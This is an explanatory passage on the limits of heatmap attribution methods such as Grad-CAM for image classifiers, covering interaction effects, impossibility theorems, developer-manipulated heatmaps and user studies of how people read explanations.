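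LAD also gives each concept a percentage, which is easy to misread. It is the concept's share of the reconstructed activations and is calculated without the class weights. Models A and B have the same activations, so they would get the same percentages for ears and coat. Removing the coat concept and recomputing the logit would tell them apart.

### Parts that work together

A heatmap gives each region one number, so it can't show whether two regions matter separately or only in combination. Here are three made-up models that score a picture of a bicycle according to whether the wheels and the handlebars are visible:

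| Model | Neither | Wheels only | Handlebars only | Both | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the parts | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Needs both parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Needs either part | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All three models would have the same Shapley heatmap for the full picture. But if a parked car hides the wheels, the score falls to 2 in one model, falls to 0 in another and stays at 4 in the third.

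To measure the interaction, the user needs all four scores:

interaction = both − wheels only − handlebars only + neither

This gives 0, 4 and −4 for the three models. Testing every pair of tiles in a 7×7 grid would take 1,176 runs with two tiles hidden, 49 with one hidden and 1 with none hidden. That is feasible for a single image, but groups of three or more tiles quickly become too many to test.

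HiResCAM's exact sum at the last layer of ResNet-50 doesn't show how the network combines parts such as wheels and handlebars. The earlier layers have already combined them into the activations, and the logit is a plain sum over the 49 positions, so no interactions remain at that point.

### What would change the prediction

People often want to know what would have to change for the model to give another answer. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a version of Grad-CAM for this, which they call a counterfactual explanation, that reverses the sign of the gradients before computing the heatmap. In their photograph of a cat and a dog, removing the regions highlighted in the counterfactual heatmap for "cat" should make the model more confident in "cat".

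Negating the gradients reverses the sign of every value in the map, so the final ReLU keeps exactly the values that ordinary Grad-CAM discards. The result adds no information to what was in the map before the ReLU. It also can't show what would happen if a sofa replaced the dog, because the calculation doesn't involve a sofa.

Grad-CAM only weakly predicts how even simple changes to an image affect the classifier's score. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the change in score with the heatmap's values. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports their claim that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two, but 0.254 is low for predicting what covering a given patch will do, even allowing for the artificial effects of the patches themselves.

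### An impossibility theorem for attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) proved that some popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its baseline output, such as the average over many inputs.
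- The method is linear, so the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.
- The model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values for the input features, are both complete and linear.

A model with one feature shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a picture, and three levels are equally common:

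| | Dark | Medium | Bright | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model C | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Score from model D | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

For a picture of medium brightness, both models give a score of 5, which is 1 above average. Brightness is the only feature, so a complete method must give it +1 in both cases. Yet brightening the picture raises model C's score by 2 and lowers model D's by 5, so someone who sees only the +1 can't tell whether brightening will raise or lower the score.

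The theorem applies to three common uses of attribution: describing how the model responds to small changes, finding spurious features, and advising someone how to get a different outcome. Its assumptions aren't enough to guarantee success, though attributions may still work for some networks. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

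Most class activation maps fall outside the theorem. Grad-CAM's averaging generally breaks completeness, and the ReLU and rescaling break both properties. HiResCAM at ResNet-50's last layer comes closest to meeting the conditions, since its values add up to the logit minus a constant. But only an average and a linear layer follow that layer, and together they are too simple a function for the theorem to apply. The map at that layer correctly predicts the effect of setting a position to zero.

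This offers little reassurance to someone who reads the heatmap as a map of pixels, because nearly the whole network lies between the pixels and layer4. If the theorem doesn't cover a method, it remains unproven whether the method works.

### Replies to the theorem

One response is to give up the theorem's assumptions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method designed to be neither complete nor linear, and cites the theorem as a main motivation. The theorem therefore does not apply to this method, but experiments are still needed to show that it performs better.

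Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the problem lies more with complex models than with particular methods. They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. A gradient is informative if the user knows that the model is linear, because the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. It is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the gradient at one point can then take any value without affecting the predictions on a finite set of other points.

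Limiting both the size of the gradient and how fast it can change helps, but limiting its size alone doesn't. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more explanations doesn't help either.

Günther and colleagues' proofs cover tabular data, leaving images for future work, and concern what a user can rule out with certainty. A trained image classifier is not an arbitrary function, and someone debugging it may be content with a conclusion that is usually right. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be a helpful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code. They see a problem in legal or safety-critical settings, where people need conclusions they can rely on.

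*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and checks the result in the proof language Lean. Suppose one model relies on the left half of a striped pattern and an equally accurate model relies on the right half. A faithful ranking puts the left half first for one model and the right half first for the other, so it can't stay the same if retraining produces the second model instead of the first. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two training runs may well produce different heatmaps for the same photograph without either being wrong.

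### Models trained to produce misleading heatmaps

A model's developer can also change its heatmaps on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three trained ImageNet classifiers and trained them further with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × heatmap penalty

The classification loss keeps the predictions accurate, while the penalty pushes the heatmap towards whatever the developer wants people to see. Heo and colleagues tried four penalties:

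- The "frame" penalty makes the heatmap highlight the edges of every picture.
- The "hide" penalty lowers the values that were highest in the original heatmap.
- The "shift" penalty moves the heatmap's centre of mass away from its original place.
- The "swap" penalty exchanges the heatmaps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures that contain both.

The table gives the share of Grad-CAM maps that met their threshold for success, followed by the model's accuracy on ImageNet:

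| Penalty | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 72.4% | –, 76.1% | –, 74.4% |
| Frame | 89.2%, 71.5% | 97.3%, 74.2% | 81.8%, 73.7% |
| Hide | 96.0%, 72.1% | 99.9%, 74.7% | 98.3%, 73.1% |
| Shift | 81.0%, 70.6% | 67.3%, 74.7% | 72.7%, 72.4% |
| Swap, elephant map | 1.0%, 71.2% | 76.0%, 75.9% | 4.0%, 71.7% |

Accuracy never fell by more than three percentage points. The swap was much less reliable than the other penalties, and on DenseNet-121 it hardly ever worked. On VGG19 it succeeded for 70% of the firetruck maps but almost none of the elephant maps.

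The ResNet-50 results are compatible with Grad-CAM being exact at that network's last layer. The extra training can change every earlier layer, so it could move evidence to the edge positions, whose receptive fields extend well into the image. It could also add the same amount to every class score at those positions, as Lerma and Lucas did by hand.

Heo and colleagues then checked whether the manipulation had changed what the model relied on. They removed parts of 10,000 pictures in different orders and compared the original model's scores with those of a DenseNet-121 trained with the "hide" penalty. When the original model's heatmaps set the order, the two models' scores fell almost identically. When the new heatmaps set it, the scores fell less than with a random order. The manipulated model was therefore still using much the same regions, and its heatmaps were wrong.

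They suggest that a regulator who has only the manipulated model couldn't detect the deception. But their own experiment points to a way to detect it without the original model, by comparing the manipulated model's heatmaps with a random order. This would catch a heatmap that highlights useless regions, but it might miss one that hides a single embarrassing cue and is otherwise correct.

Other defences had mixed results. Adding random noise to the weights didn't reveal the manipulation, and training the model to resist adversarial images didn't prevent it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, was harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false map lowered VGG19's top-five accuracy by about 10%.

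Later attacks don't always need to retrain a finished model. Günther and colleagues review this work and describe ways to manipulate many kinds of explanation, or to develop a model alongside explanations that always look harmless. They also cite a proof that auditing such explanations afterwards is hard. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post about a talk, gives the example of a lender that has to explain why it refused a loan. The lender has little reason to reveal the real cause, and it has many explanations to choose from because different methods explain the same prediction differently.

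### What people read into heatmaps

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a heatmap even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with online workers, but both used Guided Grad-CAM, so they aren't direct evidence about ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

In one study, 43 workers saw visualisations made from photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each visualisation showed. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right half the time, so 61% is a real but modest improvement over chance.

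In the other study, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for pictures that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their explanations help people trust the better model. But guided backpropagation alone achieved most of the effect, even though it fails the randomisation test. The workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its images looked cleaner. The study also included only correct predictions, so it can't show whether the explanations help people notice mistakes.

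A sensible-looking heatmap is not evidence that the model has classified the image correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals, although the model now gave both classes a probability of almost zero. The paper describes this as robustness to adversarial noise.

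In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps weren't enough to make people reject faulty models. Eshghi and colleagues note that researchers often measure faithfulness and human trust with different protocols, so a good deletion score is not evidence that a method will help people make better decisions.

Readers can also easily look at the object instead of the highlighted area. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports this problem with GPT-4o as the reader. The researchers gave it a picture of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heatmap that highlighted the wood, and asked it to identify the highlighted concept. It named the ring, even after they explained in more detail how to read the heatmap. They then switched to pictures with the less relevant areas masked out. A person may not make the same mistake, but masking is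 a simple precaution for human readers too.

### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of these methods mostly accept the criticisms but argue that an imperfect tool can still be worth using. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the opposite view "explainability perfectionism". It argues that a scenario in which a method misleads people isn't enough reason to abandon it, and that the method should be judged by whether it does more good than harm overall. The post concedes that this is hard to measure, because it would take a representative sample of real uses and a way to judge their success. Its examples are SHAP and feature effect plots, but the argument also applies to heatmaps.

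Heatmaps are easiest to justify for debugging. Grad-CAM is fast, and a developer who looks at a few hundred maps may notice a tag or a border they would never have thought of otherwise. If testing shows that the classifier doesn't rely on it, the developer has lost only an hour or two.

For models A and B, the heatmap suggests only that something about the dog's head matters. To find out what, the developer has to form a testable claim, such as "a black coat lowers the beagle logit by more than a black collar does", then edit the pictures and run the model on them. Heatmaps that look fine also don't show that the model is free of problems, because they won't reveal a colour cast or a cue that is missing from the chosen pictures.

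A heatmap is a hypothesis about why the model made a decision, and patients and loan applicants are much less able than developers to test it. They usually can't run the model on an edited picture or a changed application, and the organisation that supplies the explanation may have an interest in the outcome.
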